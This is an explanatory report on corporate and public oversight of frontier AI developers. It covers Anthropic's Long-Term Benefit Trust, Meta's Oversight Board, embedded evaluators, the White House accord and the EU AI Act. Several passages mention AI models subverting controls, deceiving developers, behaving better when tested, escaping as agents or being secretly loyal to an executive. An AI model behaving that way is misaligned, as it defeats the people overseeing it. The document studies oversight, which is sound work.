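The trustees have no vote on the release and cannot order anyone to stop it. They cannot dismiss Amodei either. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* found no such power in the prospectus. The trustees can replace directors who voted for the release and hope that the new ones vote differently. But they can't tell any director how to vote, because each has a legal duty to decide independently what is best for the company. A new majority could also dismiss Amodei,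 because the board appoints the chief executive.

The legal steps for replacing directors might take a day. Delaware law lets shareholders act by written consent instead of at a meeting, unless the charter forbids it, and the trust is the only holder of its class of shares. If the charter required a meeting, shareholders would normally need at least ten days' notice.

Other steps would probably take longer. The trustees would have to learn of the dispute, agree on what to do and find qualified people willing to join a board in the middle of a fight. In July 2026 there were four trustees, who could have split evenly. The vacant seat in October suggests that the trust does not always have a candidate waiting, although it may have had good reasons for the delay. Amodei could release the model within hours, while the trustees would plausibly need at least a few days if they have prepared a list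 of candidates, and several weeks seems more realistic if they haven't.

A late decision would still have some value. Customers use Claude through servers that Anthropic and its partners run, so a new board could withdraw the model, though it couldn't undo any attack that had already happened. The trust would be in a much worse position if Anthropic used the model only inside the company, for example to build the next one. There would be no launch date to prompt a question, and the trustees might not learn that the model existed.

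### Changing or ending the trust

The rules that protect the trust are in Anthropic's charter, which creates the Class T share, and a separate trust agreement. Loops read the charter in force before the sale and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of a large majority of several other classes. Loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

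Stokel-Walker describes the arrangements in the prospectus as very hard to change, because several parties would have to agree. According to Thezvi, however, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The employees would do so with their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. This presumably gives more say to staff who would gain less from a higher share price. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. But employees depend on the founders for their jobs, whatever they do with their stock. If thezvi is right, the trust's board majority is safe only while the founders or the staff are content with it. Both groups would lose this power at the same time, because Class E shares expire when Class F shares do.

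Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing, as quoted by KSL. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission came to hold the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would have the same loosely enforced duty as the directors of any other public benefit corporation, but nobody independent would choose them.

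### Which earlier criticisms still apply

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, made the main case against the trust before the share sale. It mainly objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. The trust was due to elect a majority of the board only by 2027, and stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms that Anthropic kept private.

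The trust's share of the board has since reached the planned level. It elected one of five directors in 2023 and now has the right to elect four of seven.

The sale changed which stockholders the trust's critics should worry about. The critics had reason to fear large investors such as Google and Amazon, which might want faster releases. Those two now hold stock without ordinary votes, and on general matters all the public investors together cannot outvote the founders. Outside shareholders are therefore less of a threat to the trust than they were, while the founders are a greater one because they now have a guaranteed majority of the general vote, which they lacked in 2023.

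Anthropic has answered part of the complaint about secrecy, since anyone can now read about the rights of each class of stock in the prospectus. But a prospectus summary may omit conditions that would matter in a dispute, so only the full trust agreement can show exactly when others may override the trustees.

The new share classes do not affect how long trustees serve. Unless Anthropic has also changed the trust agreement, a trustee who opposes the company can lose the position within a year.

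The essay also quoted *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who had worked on the trust. They wrote that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. A trust that exists for a purpose has no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duties, so the agreement has to give that right to somebody. Anthropic's choice still looks worrying, because it lets the people whom the trust is supposed to check take the trustees to court, and Anthropic could have given the right to a university or a public official as well. The founders have owned large amounts of stock since the beginning, so they are among the stockholders most likely to qualify.

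### Whether anyone represents the public

The table lists the directors whom loops and KSL identified in October 2026, and the trustees whom Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* named in July.

| Person | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Director | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Director and chair of the board | Co-founder and president of Anthropic |
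| Yasmin Razavi | Director elected by investors before the sale | Venture capital |
| Reed Hastings | Director elected by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director elected by the trust | Former official in the Trump White House |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director elected by the trust | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the trust | Global health |
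| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | National security policy |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee | Law and international affairs |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist and former head of the US central bank |

The trustees on the list have a wider range of experience than most company boards, and several have held public office, but all come from the top of business, government or policy research. None represents workers, consumers or the residents of places where Anthropic's partners build data centres. None comes from a poor country, though Shah has worked on health in poor countries.

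None of the four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic named AI safety first among the fields it wanted. Christiano would have filled that gap. Thezvi concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke is well placed to judge how AI might affect employment, which Daniela Amodei gave as a reason for his appointment, but he would need expert help to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities.

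The public did not choose any of these people for their present roles and cannot remove them. The trustees answer to one another, and the directors answer to the trust or to shareholders. Anthropic also has no charity above it, so it has made no agreement like the one that lets California's attorney general question OpenAI's managers every quarter. By Yoshua Bengio's standard, the trust brings independent people close to the company's decisions, but the group is not very inclusive.

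### A founder on the nominating committee

Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors choose or recommend candidates for its board. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to KSL.

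An arrangement meant to keep the board independent has thus allowed a founder to sit on the committee that deals with new directors. The effect may be small, because the trust still elects its own directors and the founders could already decide who fills the other three seats. But if trustees with other jobs rely on the committee to suggest candidates or check their backgrounds, a founder can influence the list for the trust's seats before the trustees see it. The trust could avoid this by running its own searches.

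Anthropic has used the exemption sparingly. According to Financial Express, it told investors that a majority of its directors were independent and that only independent directors sat on its audit and compensation committees.

### Stability and its price

In November 2023, after OpenAI nearly fell apart, investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same could happen to it. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Unlike OpenAI's directors at the time, Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' interests, and the trust can affect management only by changing who sits on the board.

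Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the founders "don't want their company to fall apart". She still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there. If directors elected by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and no class of shares would prevent them.

The defenders' best argument may be that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, so its directors have a reason to care about the share price even when they mean to put the mission first. Anthropic's trustees would lose no money if the company delayed a profitable model. They also choose more than half of the board, and the founders cannot remove those directors in an ordinary shareholder vote. On paper, the OpenAI Foundation still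 has more power, since it appoints all of the business's directors and its safety committee can halt a release.

But the features that calm investors also make the trust slow. It acts through directors, who act through managers, and each group relies on what the one closer to the work tells it. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders, which gives them regular contact with the company, but the leaders decide most of what comes up in those conversations. A trust-elected director can inspect internal records but has to know what to look for. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and their findings would help the trustees if sent to them directly.

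If the trustees failed to act, the public could not force them to. But the share sale lowered the stake shareholders need to sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, from $30 billion to $2 million at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported. A campaign group could raise that much, though courts would still apply a lenient test to the directors' decisions.

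## Meta's Oversight Board and other outside review panels

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lets an outside panel called the Oversight Board overrule some of its decisions about what people may post. The panel can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but it can only advise on Meta's general rules for posts. Despite its name, it is not a board of directors and has no part in running the company. Google and Axon, which makes police equipment, set up advisory panels with less power, and neither lasted.

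### How the Oversight Board works

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018 after scandals over privacy, hate speech and election interference, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's five-year review from December 2025, recalls a view inside the company that executives should not make such consequential decisions on their own. Supporters of outside control over AGI make much the same argument.

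Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. If Meta dislikes a ruling, it cannot take back money it has already committed. However, Meta appointed the trustees, who formally appoint the members and oversee the company. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the board's co-chairs have since joined the company's managers, which gives them a say in its strategy and budget.

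A formation committee picked the first members. A committee of the board now proposes new ones after checking their qualifications and background, and anyone may suggest a candidate. Members work part-time for three-year terms, renewable twice, and reportedly earn six-figure salaries. The bylaws require members to come from different parts of the world.

Cases come from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, or from Meta itself, and the board decides which ones to take. It then judges whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. It rules on urgent cases within 30 days of accepting them. Meta must carry out a ruling unless doing so could break the law. The board also recommends policy changes, and Meta has 60 days to respond but may reject them.

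The board used both powers in a case from September 2026. Someone had posted an AI-generated video that falsely showed a Scottish politician making a statement about refugees. Meta left it up, partly because none of its trusted partners had flagged it. The board ruled that the video was hate speech, and Meta took it down, as Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reported. The board also asked Meta to consider signs of AI manipulation when deciding which complaints to handle first, a request Meta was free to refuse.

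### How much Meta has adopted

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They cite the board's own estimate that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The 2024 annual report gave a similar figure, 74% of 317, but this included recommendations still in progress and others that Meta described as work it already did.

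Meta's count is higher but uses a looser standard. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company said it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility doesn't commit Meta to implementing a recommendation. An appendix listing the recommendations Meta was tracking in the second half of 2025 is more informative. Of the 89 entries, Meta marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and planned no further updates on the other two.

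Some recommendations changed how Meta's sites work. After the board objected to the removal of an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader, Meta allowed it, and the number of Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same accounts. The board also made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. These reviews had left harmful posts up for days. Meta later reported that it had cut the time for most of these reviews by 96%. But the public knew about cross-check only because a whistleblower revealed it.

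In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, the journalist Casey Newton concluded that the Oversight Board's rulings had "generally had limited impact", because the board hears few cases and Meta can rewrite its policies against the board's advice. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, told him it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on single posts mean very much.

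The numbers support Carozza. Meta estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produce on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean tens of millions of mistakes a quarter, while the board has issued some 200 rulings in more than five years. The board can affect most users only through changes in policy, where Meta has the final say.

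### The changes Meta made without asking

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end outside fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write to correct posts or add context. It also lifted its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta did not consult the Oversight Board, although these were among the largest changes to its rules since the board began work. That April the board made 17 recommendations about the new rules, which were already in force.

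Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reported that Meta consulted the board about taking Community Notes to other countries. But Meta asked only which countries to leave out. The board replied in March 2026 that the notes could improve debate under the right conditions, but could cause harm under repressive governments, in some elections and during conflicts. MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026) pointed out that the board did not assess the end of fact-checking in the United States.

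Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it already tracked many of the factors the board had recommended. By September it was testing the notes in Latin America and intended them to eventually replace fact-checking there, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America fact checkers are worried*. An AI developer could use an advisory panel in the same way, asking it which safeguards a new model needs but not whether to build the model.

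### Who pays after 2028

Meta has told Oversight Board members that it may stop funding the board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which cited unnamed sources in April 2026. Meta had already cut the budget significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases. One option under discussion was for the trust to separate from Meta and set up a new body to serve other technology companies.

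At the end of 2025 the board had enough money to operate until 2027. Meta has since committed enough to last through 2028 and promised to keep referring difficult cases, according to Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The trust has protected the money Meta has already paid in, but it cannot make Meta pay more, so the members' independence is weakest when their funding is due for renewal.

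An endowment would solve this problem. A $1 billion endowment that paid out 4% a year would fund a panel costing $40 million annually. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold shares, and $1 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of that. Cost would therefore be a weak reason for a frontier developer not to endow its panel.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later. Its members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Employees circulated petitions against these appointments, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned.

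Axon, which makes Tasers (electric stun weapons) and police body cameras, had an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board for three years. The board met officially twice a year and spoke with the company between meetings. An outside group, the Policing Project, did research and drafted reports for the board. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. In June 2022, Axon announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Later that year, Axon set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

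*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites both panels as failures and sets out five questions that anyone designing such a body has to answer. The table applies these questions to the three panels.

| Question | Oversight Board | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are its responsibilities? | Ruling on posts and advising on policy, but Meta can change policy without asking | Advising Google on AI | Advising on police technology, but Axon announced the school drones without asking |
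| What is its legal form? | A trust and a company, both separate from Meta | A council that Google set up and could close | A panel that Axon set up and could replace |
| Who sits on it? | Experts from many countries, who help choose their successors | Google's own choices, two of whom its staff opposed | Axon's own choices at first |
| How does it decide, and do its decisions bind? | Rulings on posts bind Meta, but policy advice does not | Advice only | Advice only |
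| What resources does it have? | Several years' funding in advance, but it depends on Meta for information and new money | It closed too soon to show | Small fees, few meetings and outside staff support |

Google's council failed because of who was on it. Stronger powers would not have saved it, and might have made employees object even more. The members of Axon's board worked with the company for three years, so membership was probably not the main problem there. That board failed because Axon could decide when to consult it. A written requirement to consult the board before announcing any new weapon would have addressed this.

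Meta avoided both of these failures but left gaps in the board's responsibilities and resources. The board's power over posts could also be hard to enforce because it rests on an agreement with Meta. Courts usually award money for a broken agreement rather than ordering a company to keep it, and the right amount for a post that Meta refused to take down would be hard to set. Powers attached to a class of shares, like those of Anthropic's trust, are usually easier to enforce. The board reports that Meta has honoured every ruling so far.

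### What Yoshino and Lemos proposed for AI companies

In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos argued that frontier developers should set up similar bodies. They were replying to a post by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for both legislation and self-governance. They agreed that legislation is necessary but thought it would always lag behind the technology.

Under this proposal, each body would make specific decisions about whether a company is living up to its stated values, and would publish its reasons. Its funding would be irrevocable. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. Some decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

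The body would also need standards that the company can't change at will. These could come from a charter, from international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses, or from a "constitution" like the one Anthropic has published for Claude. Suzanne Nossel, another Oversight Board member, has objected that Anthropic's constitution has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. A review body could enforce such a constitution.

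Yoshino and Lemos recommend a version of their own institution, which they admit is "far from perfect". Several of their terms would fix its known faults. Truly irrevocable funding, for example, would have to go beyond what Meta provides. But they do not specify which decisions should bind the company or define the body's remit. This leaves a gap similar to the Oversight Board's. A panel with binding power over complaints about Claude's answers would satisfy many of their terms, but it would have no say over whether Anthropic built or released a more dangerous model.

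It is also uncertain whether any developer would volunteer. Meta hoped other social media companies would follow its example, but by the end of 2025 none had.

### A post can go back up, but a model may not come back

The Oversight Board hears appeals after Meta has acted, and it may reverse a decision weeks or months later. The delay is tolerable because Meta can usually restore a post it should have left up.

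Even with posts, a correction can come too late to matter. In October 2026 Meta removed accounts belonging to activists behind the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, on the same weekend they had planned nationwide demonstrations. Meta blamed an automated error, apologised and said everything was working again. After the weekend, the board criticised Meta for taking so long to fix the problem, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

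The delay could matter far more with a dangerous model. Withdrawing the model would not undo an attack, and a developer that had published it for anyone to download couldn't recall the copies. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight "before, not after, a catastrophe occurs", but the appeals system they know best mostly operates afterwards.

Internal use is harder still, because there may be nobody to file an appeal. Facebook users know when their posts disappear, but outsiders may never hear of a model that a company uses only internally. Employees might know, so a panel could take appeals from them and protect their identities. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a contact point for whistleblowers, though they warn that handling this badly could make things worse.

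A panel that reviewed models would therefore need the opposite default from the Oversight Board's. The company would have to submit each model above a certain capability level and wait for approval before releasing it or using it internally. This is more practical than it would be for social media, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and the panel could examine every one.

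The panel would still have to judge evidence that is much harder to interpret than a post. It would have to rely on the developer's tests or have the staff and access to run its own. Human rights law would help it decide whether a model wrongly refuses to discuss politics, but gives little guidance on how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues list setting such thresholds as one of the main difficulties in assessing AI risk. They also warn that the company's teams might check a model less carefully if they expect a panel to catch what they miss.

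The Oversight Board's method fits other decisions at an AI company much better, such as banning users, changing what models will discuss and cutting off customers. Developers can reverse most of these decisions, and a panel that heard appeals could build up public precedents, as the Oversight Board has done.

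## The outside checks on AI developers proposed or enacted in 2026

In 2026 several AI executives and governments proposed outside reviews of frontier developers, some of which would begin long before a model's release. By December evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to admit four groups. Both companies chose their own reviewers, and neither gave them the power to stop a release. The European Commission, by contrast, can tell a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. Neither the evaluators' published terms nor the accord that six companies signed at the White House covers a company's plan for who would control AGI.

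### Hassabis's standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

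The new body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as "Frontier-class". At first, the developer would voluntarily submit the model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, for deception, and for attempts to evade safety rules. Once these tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

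Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to make that change. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members, such as Turing Award winners, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects, but he did not specify who would appoint them. He also did not name a penalty for releasing a model that had failed the tests. FINRA can fine or expel a broker because American law makes most brokers join it, and an AI body would need a similar law to have the same power.

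The proposal would also miss some of the most important models. Even the later, binding test might not apply to an AGI system that a developer used only internally, because the developer would not be deploying it in the American market. Hassabis suggested, however, that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough, which would affect models still in development.

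Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, but The Information wrote that such praise "won't get us far". Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his version would let the government block a release from the first day.

The US government had just shown that it could stop a model without either body. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". The same month President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to new models and gave the National Security Agency a central role. Breaking Defense's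 *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that this arrangement was also voluntary.

Hassabis hoped to have his standards body running before the end of the year. In September the White House chose instead to let each company find its own auditor.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such "embedded" evaluators can watch a model's development and question the people responsible for it, whereas earlier reviewers usually tested a nearly finished model.

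Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. A month later it let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

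METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

Most evaluators will have fewer rights than METR. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

- **First level.** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started here by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
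- **Second level.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute.
- **Third level.** Evaluators have similar publication rights and something close to an employee's access. METR is at this level.

These terms came from bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and one source said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic can presumably change the terms again for the next evaluator, because no law sets them.

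### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro summarised their tasks in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the broadest task of the four. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to explain publicly what the team could not examine.

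METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part. Transluce will list its requests and OpenAI's answers in its public report.

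Transluce said this access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the pilots therefore fell short of Altman's September promise. He noted that OpenAI had tied the pilots to the weaker White House accord and had not mentioned the promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise.

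### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company committed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full. The company monitors its own models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

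The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That wording does not cover whether the controls are strict enough. If a company's rule is to investigate an escaped AI agent within a week, and it always does so, the auditor could report that the control works as intended, even though an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

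Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord names no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards but did not promise to publish the audits, and the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores a bad result. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump called the document "morally binding" but that it created no new regulatory requirements.

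The board committee may be the most useful part because directors, unlike an outside auditor, can order managers to act. But a founder with voting control can replace directors who use that power too freely.

### State bills and the European Commission

State legislators have also taken up outside review, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its certificate to help argue that it had taken reasonable care.

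Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to accept review voluntarily. But if two certifiers competed for business, developers would tend to prefer the one with easier tests, unless the attorney general withdrew that certifier's approval. The incentive is also weakest for the gravest risks, since the protection would matter little after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or left no working courts.

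In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, restricted their conflicts of interest and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have given auditors any authority over a model, but rules like these would make reviews under other laws more trustworthy.

The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be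 fined up to $1.5 billion.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can also call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Its explanatory text also excludes some models that a company uses only for internal processes, so a European regulator might have little authority over an AGI system until its developer began selling access to it.

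### Who appoints, who pays and who can refuse

| Scheme | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer examines | Whether a refusal stops anything | Penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body (proposal) | Not settled, though most board members would be independent | Mostly industry | Dangerous abilities and deception in frontier models | Not at first; later a failed model could not enter the US market | None named | Not settled |
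| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic supplies offices and equipment, and expects nonprofits to fund their own pilots | Risks, incidents and company practices | No | None | METR's report, with limited redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, with computing costs covered by OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | No | None | A redacted report on released models only |
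| White House accord | Each company | Not settled, but probably each company | Whether controls work as intended | No, unless the company's board acts | None | No required publication |
| SB 813 (2025 form) | The developer, from bodies approved by the attorney general | Probably developers, through fees | Models and their safeguards | No, because certification is optional | Loss of the certificate and its help in court | Annual reports from the certifiers |
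| AB 1405 (2025 form) | Whoever orders the audit, from registered auditors | Whoever orders the audit | Whatever the audit covers | No | Complaints to the state about an auditor's misconduct | The register of auditors |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | Compliance and systemic risks | Yes, usually after release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | A list of models with systemic risk, and developers' summaries of training data |

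Outsiders can still act after something has gone wrong. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company, ITPro reported. A court may eventually order changes.

### Models, safety procedures and security

Until recently, outside reviewers usually tested a model directly, just before release, by giving it dangerous tasks, trying to break its safeguards and reading its reasoning for signs of deceit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing comes too late or reveals too little. A model can do harm before release, while the company is using it internally; many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself; and a model may behave better when it recognises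 a test.

The Hugging Face attack involved the first two. Someone who received the finished model months later could have tested it thoroughly without learning how the attack came about.

A review of safety procedures covers what an AI company does with its models day to day. An evaluator might check whether the company automatically monitors every internal use, how quickly staff investigate alarms and who has authority to shut down a test. To do this, the evaluator needs to see incident records and speak privately with employees.

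Security reviewers check whether anyone could steal a model or alter it without permission. Hassabis would encourage laboratories to protect their systems and vet key staff, but he listed these as good practice rather than part of the test a model must pass. The EU's law, by contrast, requires security measures.

### What a review of control plans would have to read

The public would not learn from any of these examinations whom an AGI system will obey. Apollo Research's comes closest, because it will look for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions. But a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be following the intentions of the person in charge. Apollo could find evidence of such loyalty in the training data, although looking for it is not part of its task.

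A review of a company's control plans would have to start with who has access to its strongest models. Evaluators would need a list of who can use each model, each person's limits and the usage records. They would also need to know who can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), switch off its safeguards or assign it large amounts of computing power. They would then have to compare these records. For instance, a policy might give directors and executives the same access, while the logs showed that only two executives had ever used the version without safeguards.

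A reviewer would next examine the instructions that the model learns to obey. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, but a reviewer would have to compare any such document with the training data, the rules for rewarding the model and the hidden instructions it receives in use. The most important question is whose orders the model follows when two people disagree. A reviewer could test this by posing as the chief executive and telling the model to hide a safety report from the board. If the model complied, the board could not rely on it for information.

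The rules for succession and emergencies may be harder to find, because companies scatter them among charters, contracts and security procedures. Suppose a board dismisses its chief executive on a Friday evening. The reviewer should be able to establish:

- how quickly he loses access to the models, and who could restore it;
- who can give the models orders until the board appoints a successor;
- whether an executive can bypass normal approvals by declaring an emergency, and who ends that emergency;
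- whether a cloud provider or a government has a contractual right to take over, copy or switch off the system.

The last of these matters because outside companies often own the computers, as Microsoft did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

Current terms could block access to several of these documents. METR can't see legally privileged information at Anthropic, which may include lawyers' advice on who is allowed to take over in a crisis. The ban on seeing the models' architecture would probably matter less, since a hidden loyalty is more likely to show in training data or behaviour. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an AGI system might well begin as one.

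Publishing a full list of who has access to what would help thieves and anyone planning to seize control. But a reviewer could publish the rules and say whether the company follows them, while keeping names and technical details confidential. A company could also change its plan after the review, so it would need to tell the reviewer about any changes and get approval before changing the most important rules.

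### Reviewers paid by those they review

Accenture has several business ties to Anthropic, the company it will examine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

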